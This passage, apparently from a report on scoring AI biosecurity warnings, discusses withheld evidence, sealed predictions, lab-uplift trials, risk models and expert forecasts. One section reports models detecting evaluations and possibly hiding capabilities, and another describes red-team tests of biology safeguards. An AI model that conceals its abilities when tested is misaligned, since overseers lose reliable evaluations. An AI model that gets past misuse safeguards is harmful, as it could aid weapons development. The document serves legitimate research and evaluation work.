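Economists commonly argue that sellers with good products will prove their quality if they can, so buyers should assume the worst of any seller who could offer proof but doesn't. By the same reasoning, a developer with strong evidence for a warning would publish it, so withholding the evidence suggests that it is weak.

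Suppose a developer would publish its method and result 60% of the time if its evidence of danger were strong, and 20% of the time if it were weak. Silence would then have a probability of 40% if the evidence were strong and 80% if it were weak, so it would halve the odds that the evidence is strong. But if strong evidence is itself dangerous to publish, the developer might release it only 10% of the time, while releasing harmless, weak evidence 40% of the time. Silence would then have probabilities of 90% and 60%, and would raise the odds by half.

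Withholding evidence doesn't always mean a warning is unfounded, but it doesn't make the warning much more credible either. If readers treated secrecy as a sign of strong evidence, people with weak evidence would withhold it too, and readers could no longer use secrecy to tell strong evidence from weak.

Treating an omission as evidence against a warning works best when the missing fact would have been easy and safe to disclose. Anthropic's 2023 study did not report how many experts took part, which counts modestly against it. Its omission of the model's answers is not evidence either way, since they could be unsafe to publish. Even the missing number of experts deserves some charity, because developers had few norms for reporting such work in 2023, and a team that has done exploratory interviews may not have a clear effect size to report.

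Anthropic never publishes its nuclear results, so their absence doesn't show whether they were good or bad. Missing biology results are harder to interpret. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Claude Opus 4.6 for a week in biology and a week in computer security. Anthropic reports that the security tests found new software vulnerabilities but gives no finding from the biology tests. The omission could be due to classification, caution or an unremarkable result.

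When a company appears to have published no evidence, readers should also check that this is true. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed human trials of biological uplift at seven AI developers, with one at Anthropic and none at the other six. OpenAI was among the six, although it had already published its study of GPT-4, so "none" in such a list evidently doesn't mean that a company has never run a trial.

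### Sealed predictions

A warner can commit to a prediction now and reveal it later, using a cryptographic fingerprint called a hash:

1. The warner writes down the prediction, its probability, the deadline and the rule for settling it, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. A standard program turns the document into a short fingerprint. Changing even one letter gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the text.
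3. The warner publishes the fingerprint immediately and the document after the deadline.
4. Anyone can run the program on the document and check that the fingerprints match.

The random characters stop readers from guessing. Without them, someone could compute the fingerprints of a few likely sentences and see which one matched.

Anthropic has used this method in computer security. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published 15 fingerprints in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The fingerprints were of reports and attack programs for software flaws that the model had found, most of them still unfixed. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. They admitted that the fingerprints do not prove what the files contain, and that the files "could be empty".

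A forecaster can still seal two opposite predictions and open only the correct one, or never open an embarrassing one. A public register would help if it listed every sealed prediction by each forecaster and counted the unopened ones as wrong. Opening sealed evidence can be riskier in biology than in software, because instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, while a software flaw becomes much less dangerous once people have installed the fix. Someone issuing a biosecurity warning should therefore seal only the forecast, for example that a trial will find at least a doubling of novices' scores, and leave out the hazardous evidence behind it.

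### Outside review

A developer can show everything to a reviewer, who publishes a verdict without the sensitive parts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a good example, though it concerns sabotage by AI models rather than biology. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It judged whether each redaction was justified and whether the hidden text affected any of its disagreements. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, found significant weaknesses in the report's reasoning, and said the hidden text had little influence on its conclusions. It also thought Anthropic could safely have published part of one redacted passage.

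Even a careful reviewer sees only what the developer provides. METR dropped or softened some criticisms after Anthropic replied privately, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of those replies. A developer can also limit the scope of a review. When OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss to be dangerous, it asked METR (2025) to review the method, but considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI published lists of those it had adopted and those it had not, so readers can at least judge the refusals.

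In biology, reviewers' conclusions are often unpublished. Anthropic said that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute would receive a minimally redacted copy of its report on Claude Opus 4.6's capabilities. Their scrutiny may well have improved the company's work, but outsiders can't use an unpublished review to score a warning.

### Publishing the design and the effect size

A developer can keep the task materials private and still describe who took part, what each group could use, how graders marked the work and how large the difference was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives average scores of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without it in a trial of weapons planning. The ratio is 2.53, and the threshold for concern is 2.8. The report also gives an uncertainty of 13 points around the 63%, so readers can see that the result was too close to the threshold to be reassuring. In *Estimating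 Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) likewise describe how they retrained gpt-oss to maximise its biological abilities and how it then compared with other models.

Outsiders still can't tell whether a hidden task resembles what an attacker would have to do. A developer can also change the threshold for a warning. In another trial, Anthropic asked experts to write a laboratory protocol for a virus and counted the critical failures out of 18. It had earlier registered an average below 4.5 as an important signal of growing capability. For Claude Opus 4.6, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, which makes a warning harder to trigger. The group using the model averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect the verdict. Readers can check this only because Anthropic published both thresholds.

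### Release after a delay

A warner can also promise to publish the withheld material on a fixed date, or once a defence is in place. The warner should say what is missing and why, and preferably leave the material with a third party who will release it even if the warner changes their mind. The 135-day limit in Anthropic's security work is a promise of this kind, although Anthropic holds the files itself.

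Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes the closest case in biosecurity, the Paraphrase Project. The project's researchers found that AI design tools could help dangerous DNA orders get past the software that suppliers use to screen them. They kept this confidential while they worked with suppliers on improvements, then published the finding in 2025 and left the most sensitive data with an independent biosecurity organisation, which vets people who ask for it. This staged release suits biology better than a fixed delay, since some of the data may never be safe to release to everyone.

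Publishing the evidence after a delay would improve the public record, provided the warner doesn't keep extending the deadline. It would still come too late for the decision the evidence was meant to inform. Officials who heard Anthropic's warning in 2023 had to decide without the scores whether to act. The 2023 model is long out of date, and publishing its average scores, the number of experts and the number of areas would give an attacker nothing useful. Under a three-year limit, Anthropic would have released these figures in July 2026.

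## Capability tests as a substitute for attacks

Since there are no AI-assisted biological attacks to count, researchers can instead test what AI models can do, or what people can do with their help. These tests can serve as what medical researchers call surrogate endpoints, measures that stand in for outcomes they can't wait for. For example, a trial that counts strokes needs thousands of patients and several years, so researchers often measure blood pressure instead.

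A surrogate works only if changes in it reliably track changes in the outcome. Blood pressure qualifies, because lowering it has reduced strokes in trials of many different drugs. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to be a poor surrogate. Patients who had them were more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but over about ten months 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

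Irregular heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them did not prevent it. Tests of AI could fail in the same way. People who can answer difficult virology questions are usually good at laboratory work, because they learned the answers by doing it. A novice who gets the same answers from a chatbot has not had that training and may lack the laboratory skill.

Doctors discovered their mistake by counting deaths. Researchers cannot check an AI test against AI-enabled attacks in that way, but they can check the earlier claims in the chain against each other by testing whether models that score well on questions also help people in a laboratory. Two studies of 2025 models allow that comparison.

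### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions are about troubleshooting failed virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8%. It beat 94% of the experts when compared with each one on questions from that expert's specialty.

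After that, nobody could reasonably say that chatbots knew less than specialists. The test is much weaker evidence about uplift, because o3 answered with no person using it. The model also got more than half the questions wrong, and a novice would probably act on a bad answer that a virologist might recognise.

Biology benchmarks were more useful when models were failing them. One of the organisers of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), explains that companies used to show that their models did worse than experts on these benchmarks, which helped rule out risks. A low score is good evidence that a model can't replace an expert, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can.

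### The Active Site trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people instead. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups worked without human guidance in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

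Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome, which was finishing three core tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. These are the headline results:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, the core task most people finished | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not significant) |
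| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (significant) |
| Core tasks, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of the group reached each intermediate step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These signs of modest help deserve less weight than the main outcome because Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and counting only people who attended regularly partly undoes the random assignment.

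The main result is weak evidence too, because only nine people finished all three tasks, four from the AI group and five from the other. If AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and this split had a probability of about 24%. If AI doubled the success rate, about two-thirds of the finishers should have come from the AI group, and the probability of this split was about 10%. If AI tripled the rate, it was about 4%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.5 against a doubling and 6.5 against a tripling. A minister who initially thought no effect and a doubling equally likely should end up about 71% confident in no effect.

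Hong and colleagues designed their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So even if AI did double the odds, the trial would probably have found no significant difference.

### Why the two results differ

The tests examine different claims in the chain. A model can answer questions correctly without being able to get a novice through eight weeks of laboratory work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask, what to follow up or when an answer is wrong. Many novices also made limited use of the models, and four in ten never uploaded an image, although heavier use did not predict success in the cell culture task.

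Some of the difficulty was probably physical skill, which is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Newer models were more accurate.

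How reassuring the trial is depends on which explanation is right. If hands-on skill was the obstacle, better chatbots will help slowly. If bad advice was the obstacle, each improvement in the models should help, and the 2025 result is already a poor guide. SecureBio helped create the virology test, so it has some interest in showing that the trial does not discredit the test. But the chats are direct evidence about what went wrong, and they suggest that both obstacles were present.

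### Results from the second half of 2026

The 2025 scores are out of date because o3 and the models in the trial have had several successors. Newer tests don't fully support either the alarming headline or the reassuring one.

AI seems to help much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* discusses the Active Site trial alongside a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

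In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but does not think it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, treats that model the same way. These judgments go further than anything Hong and colleagues measured. The models are newer, but a developer choosing safeguards also has good reason to assume an ability before anyone has demonstrated it in a laboratory.

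Anthropic has since tested Mythos 5.2 with teams of experts, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

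The participants' impressions deserve little weight. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached the company's next threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell how much higher the number would have to be to cross it.

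Outside testers also found improvement without a sudden jump. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's November model as highly capable on biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models.

Models do worse when a test resembles ordinary research. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built the 20 tasks in *LabBench* from real laboratory records at their company, Gamow Labs. In each task, an AI agent received the evidence available at some point in a project and had to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which the company based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Their responses to a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply that hint but a novice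 usually could not, so current models may be more useful to the disgruntled virologist than to the beginner.

### From a test result to a yearly risk

A score is not a risk. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world danger. Righetti, who also helped to run the Active Site trial, tried to bridge the gap for the Centre for the Governance of AI with the six-parameter model of a lone attacker or very small group. The parameters are:

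1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths if it does

Multiplying the first four gives the expected number of successful releases a year. In the table, an arrow leads from Righetti's estimate without further AI progress to the estimate with AI coaching and no new safeguards.

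| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful releases per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

Righetti's tables label the third row as the share caught or stopped, but the arithmetic works only if it is the share who get through. The releases add up to about 0.008 a year without coaching and 0.057 with it. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives 0.16% and 1.1% a year, close to Righetti's published 0.15% and 1.05%. In Righetti's simulations, which draw each parameter from a range, the middle estimate of expected deaths with coaching is 14,000 a year. That is lower than the product of the central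 figures because a few very large epidemics pull the average up.

A trial's result would go into the second parameter of the calculation. If the pooled estimate from Active Site, a ratio of 1.32, applied to everyone without a biology PhD and nothing else changed, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%. At the top of the interval, 2.35, it would reach 0.22%. Applying the ratio this way is crude, since the trial's tasks were simpler than a complete project. Even a clear result about novices would leave much of the argument open, because biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk in the model without AI coaching, and the trial did not test them. If AI doubled their success rate, as Righetti assumes coaching would, that alone would raise the risk to about 0.28%.

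The 11 reviewers disagreed widely, and in several cases one reviewer's range for a parameter did not overlap another's. The median reviewer thought coaching would give about 350,000 people the ability to make a virus, while Righetti's figure was 981,000. The reviewers' typical range spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths, so the uncertainty grew with each step away from what a laboratory can measure. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before giving their numbers, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

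### Objections to capability tests

Once every leading model beats the experts on a benchmark, a high score is about as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, so its likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Developers still run such benchmarks, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists one on virology troubleshooting. They are also writing harder ones. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which the model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis. Its 21 results come from academics who have not yet published them, so the model can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks, because benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily lab work.

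Models will eventually reach the top scores on harder questions too, so someone has to keep checking the questions against what people can do. METR proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with benchmarks covering the models released in between, much as doctors use blood pressure between large trials. The main difficulty is that trials are slow. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Money is a smaller problem, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. Recruitment is also manageable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of a pre-release model with the internet that had 527 usable teams across four fields. But a late trial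 helps only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

Models may notice they are being tested and hide what they can do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test shaped a real choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. Those audits examine conduct, not biology, but Anthropic also listed undetected test awareness among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report. A model can't fake knowledge it lacks, so this problem weakens reassuring results but has almost no effect on alarming ones. Laboratory trials are probably less affected, because the questions come from people running real experiments and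 look much like ordinary use.

Laboratory work is only one of several steps in an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants did not have to avoid detection, so the trial may overstate what a novice attacker could do. It may also understate it. METR points out that participants can be slow to learn how to use AI, and that other people may build better tools around a model in the months after its release. Forecasters whom Righetti consulted expected about 85% of the successes among science graduates to come from people who worked for at least six months, three times as long as the trial. Righetti estimates that only about one in six would-be attackers who put in a month would continue for six months.

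A trial can still refute the warning about novices but can't confirm it, because the warning is correct only if every step holds.

Intent is the hardest gap to close, because no capability test measures it. Without Righetti's assumption that easier work would tempt more people to try, the coached risk would be about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%, so the assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase. Making it a separate parameter at least lets a sceptic reject it and keep the rest of the estimate.

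### Claims that tests can settle

A scorer can split a warning into its claims and match each to the evidence that bears on it:

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on virology questions | Benchmarks | True for troubleshooting questions since 2025 |
| AI helps novices do laboratory work | Randomised laboratory trials | A large effect is unlikely for mid-2025 models; open for current ones |
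| AI helps trained scientists make a weapon | Trials with trained scientists, which are harder to design | Open |
| Safeguards block dangerous requests | Attempts to get past them | Testable for each version of a model |
| Someone will try to cause harm | Police and intelligence evidence | Capability tests can't settle it |
| An attack would kill many people | Data on natural epidemics, as a rough guide | Capability tests can't settle it |

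The trial is most useful for refuting exaggerated claims. The claim that mid-2025 chatbots made novices five times as likely to succeed was almost certainly wrong, but the results are consistent with either a 50% improvement or none.

Safeguard tests can give a clear answer quickly. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in one misuse test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered only if the filters had failed.

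## Resolvable questions and pre-registered forecasts

A test result counts for or against a forecaster only if the forecaster said beforehand what it would be. Pre-registration meets this requirement because the forecaster records the prediction and the scoring method before anyone knows the result. A neutral judge must also be able to settle the question. Martin Rees and Steven Pinker made a public bet on biological catastrophe with a deadline and a casualty threshold, but they still needed four years after the deadline to settle it.

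### The Rees-Pinker bet

Rees, a British astronomer, predicted in 2002 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident as harmful as a terrorist attack. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, took the other side of the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), which the two men wrote together, restates Pinker's argument that a kind of disaster that has never happened is unlikely, and that few people both want mass destruction and have the skill to cause it.

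Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. The science writer Matt Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In January 2021 most experts thought it had jumped from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men preferred to wait for better evidence. In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus would decide the bet. *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved No, so Pinker won.

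By then both men leaned towards a laboratory origin. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted that way, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6. In *Betting men*, a letter to The Spectator, Pinker (2024) called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and agreed that winning it would not resolve the scientific question.

The origin of COVID-19 is still an open question. In March 2024, a panel of superforecasters at Good Judgment (2024) gave a natural origin a 74% chance, a research-related accident 25%, and other unnatural causes 1%. In *COVID’s origins*, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group write that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source. But in October, Weissman (2026) concluded in *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* that the odds strongly favour a research-related origin.

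Whether Pinker or Rees forecast better depends on the virus's origin. Suppose Pinker had put the risk at 5% and Rees at 50%, though neither published such a number. Rees would get a Brier score of 0.25 either way (lower is better). Pinker would get 0.0025 if the virus was natural and 0.90 if it came from research, so Pinker's expected score is better only if the chance of a research origin is below about 27%. Pinker's expected score is slightly better at Good Judgment's estimate of 25%, but Rees's is much better at Pinker's own estimate of 60%.

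### What went wrong with the wording

The bet's rules did not prevent any of this. Under Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, every bet on the site has even odds and a clear winner, partly to force "lucidity in the original terms". Even odds also hide how likely a forecaster thinks the event is, since someone who gives it 5% and someone who gives it 45% would both take Pinker's side. Rees says he fervently hoped to lose, so he may have been issuing a warning more than an estimate. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, calls the site dysfunctional as a prediction market.

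The 2022 rule fixed the vagueness but introduced a worse fault, because it relied on agencies that had no reason to speak. Ridley found that, of the 11 agencies listed, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had taken no position, seven counterparts elsewhere had expressed no view, and Public Health England no longer existed. Their silence counted as No. Suppose the chance of two agencies speaking up was 5% if the virus came from a laboratory and 0.5% if it did not. Someone who began with Pinker's 60% probability of a laboratory origin should then have ended at 59%. The 588 forecasters on Metaculus, who gave Yes a 1% chance, were right about the agencies, but that is almost no evidence about where the virus came from.

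Rees would have won the bet if the rule had counted any two government agencies. By 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Lessons from the COVID lab-leak fiasco*, the FBI had concluded with moderate confidence, and the US Department of Energy with low confidence, that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory. Four other intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin. Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) required only one federal body, but it still resolved as "Ambiguous", after attracting a 37% forecast.

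The event also needed a more precise definition. Good Judgment's 25% covers the possibility that researchers caught a natural virus during fieldwork. That case would probably not count under the Metaculus wording, because the infection happened outside a laboratory. The term "bioerror" could be read either way.

Rees and Pinker were friendly and disagreed only about the forecast, but question writers should plan for people who will argue over every word once they know which answer suits them. Writers can prepare by naming a source that is obliged or already committed to report, naming a judge, and deciding in advance what happens if the evidence stays unclear. They should also treat "nobody reported anything" and "it did not happen" as separate outcomes instead of recording both as No.

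### Questions that resolve before any attack

A question about an attack may take decades to settle, so a forecaster needs questions about earlier events, such as the result of a laboratory trial or whether a safeguard holds. But a question can resolve cleanly and still be uninformative, as the agencies' silence illustrates, so its writer has to check that the answer would change someone's estimate of the risk.

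The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional trees to find questions that bear on a distant event people care about. Researchers ask forecasters which earlier events would most change their minds about the distant one. Each earlier event becomes a fork in the tree, and forecasters estimate the probability of each branch and the risk if that branch occurs. The researchers can then rank the candidate questions by how informative they are.

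Suppose a minister puts the yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.3% and considers three questions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Question | Chance of Yes | Risk if Yes | Risk if No | Average change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI significantly help novices in the next large laboratory trial? | 25% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.15 points |
| Will an AI system run a whole virology project unaided this year? | 1% | 1.5% | 0.29% | 0.02 points |
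| Will a new model beat virologists on another benchmark? | 50% | 0.31% | 0.29% | 0.01 points |

If *c* is the chance of a Yes and the two risks are *u*₁ and *u*₀, the average change is 2*c*(1 − *c*)|*u*₁ − *u*₀|. A good question therefore needs an uncertain answer and a large gap between the two risks. The second question has the largest gap, but the minister is nearly sure of the answer. The third is equally likely to resolve Yes or No, but neither answer would change the risk estimate.

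The tree also exposes inconsistent forecasts. The risk before the answer must equal the probability-weighted average of the two branches. In the first row, that is 0.25 × 0.6% + 0.75 × 0.2% = 0.3%. A forecaster whose estimate would rise on a Yes but stay the same on a No is being inconsistent, and can fix this by lowering the No branch or raising the starting figure.

Righetti has in effect built one fork of such a tree. The sevenfold increase in the model of a lone attacker depends on two results, each of which could be observed without an attack. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus of a given difficulty. In the second, an expert panel judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

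Questions about developers' own announcements are easier to check but harder to interpret, because the company decides the answer and can flag a model as high-risk purely as a precaution. For example, Metaculus has run a question on whether OpenAI would flag a high risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 2025.

Here are two questions that try to avoid these faults.

| | Laboratory trial | Safeguards |
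|---|---|---|
| Question | Will novices with a leading AI model complete laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet? | Will a hired team get past the biology safeguards of a leading public AI model within 200 hours? |
| Trial or model | The first randomised trial to start after 1 January 2027 with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling | The model in first place on a named public ranking on 1 June 2027 |
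| Yes if | The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates lies entirely above 1, on the outcome registered in advance | The model correctly answers at least half of 40 sealed questions that it refuses when the team asks them directly |
| Source | The trial's first public report | The team's public statement, which gives only the count |
| Judge | A statistician whom both sides choose in advance | Three virologists who do not know the forecasts |
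| Void if | No such trial reports by the end of 2029 | No such test takes place by the end of 2027 |

The 80% requirement is meant to make a No resolution informative. The Active Site trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A statistically insignificant result from such a trial is only about 1.5 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles those odds. With an 80% chance of detection, the ratio is nearly 5.

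The sponsors of the second question pay for the test and the verdict, so neither depends on an official body's willingness to speak. Sealing the questions and reporting only the count keeps hazardous answers out of the record. Because the test date is public, the developer could still strengthen its safeguards just beforehand. Choosing the date at random within a six-month window would help.

### The 2025 survey of experts

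Forecasters have already answered questions of this conditional kind. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about AI abilities. These are some of the median expert's answers:

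| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. Safeguards and screening together removed about nine-tenths of the increase in the third row. The safeguards in that scenario were demanding, though. They included defences against attempts to bypass a model's refusals and a requirement that the best models be proprietary. Developers still publish the weights of capable models, so the 0.4% does not describe the risk under present policy.

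The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A model that answers troubleshooting questions well is several steps away from a world in which half of all amateurs can make a virus, yet the median expert found the test score slightly more alarming. Some experts may have taken a high score as a sign of many other abilities. The medians may also be noisy, and experts may not have thought clearly about 13 hypothetical worlds in a row. Either way, the numbers support the claim that experts expect capable AI to raise the risk severalfold, but not fine comparisons between abilities.

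The experts were badly wrong about timing. Most thought the abilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040, and *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the median respondent expected AI to meet the virology test condition after 2030. OpenAI's o3 met it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

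If these answers are taken literally, the median expert should have raised the estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5% in April 2025. There is no sign that experts did so. Later that year the institute surveyed another group, which included 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and the median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The two groups were different, and some members of the second may have been relying on safeguards that developers had added. But a simpler explanation is that people overstate how much a hypothetical result would change their estimates, because it is easy to imagine the result as part of a more dangerous world, and the rest of the world looks much the same when it actually arrives.

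### Forecasting the Active Site trial

The second group's main task was to predict, before the results came out, what share of novices in each group of the Active Site trial would finish all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 77 people (the 47 experts and 30 superforecasters) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of the two |
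|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group expected AI to help, and every group overestimated how well the novices would do. If each novice with AI had had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%.

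Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The comparison between virologists and everyone else on the AI group came nearest, with a p-value of 0.065 against the usual cut-off of 0.05. Parry and colleagues also randomly redrew the samples of forecasters many times, and superforecasters had the lowest error and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the redraws. They call the ordering robust, which is too strong a word for odds of about three to one. All the forecasts concern a single trial, so one unexpected laboratory result made everyone wrong in the same direction.

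The virologists' forecasts look better if we judge them on uplift, which the trial was designed to measure. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, and the trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks was 1.32. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the chance of success. These are ratios of group medians, and individual members may have had other ratios in mind. The trial was too small to show which group was right about uplift, but it did refute the forecasters' estimates of how often beginners succeed at all. The virologists may have overestimated beginners because they had forgotten how hard the work was when they started.

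The same respondents had also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate. Half of the answers lay between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That revision is a sensible size. The main result favours "no effect" over "AI doubles success" by a ratio of about 2.5. A forecaster who thought these two equally likely, and put the outbreak risk at 0.2% in the first case and 0.4% in the second, would start at 0.3% and should move to about 0.26% after the trial. The finding that novices usually fail even with good equipment justifies a slightly larger revision. Respondents cut their estimates of novices' ability to carry out a complete virus-making protocol by much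 more than they cut the outbreak risk, which makes sense if they think other factors, such as intent, also limit attacks.

The survey's most useful feature for later scoring is that respondents also said how they would react to other results. They imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models:

| Novices with AI who finish the core tasks | Median outbreak risk |
|---|---|
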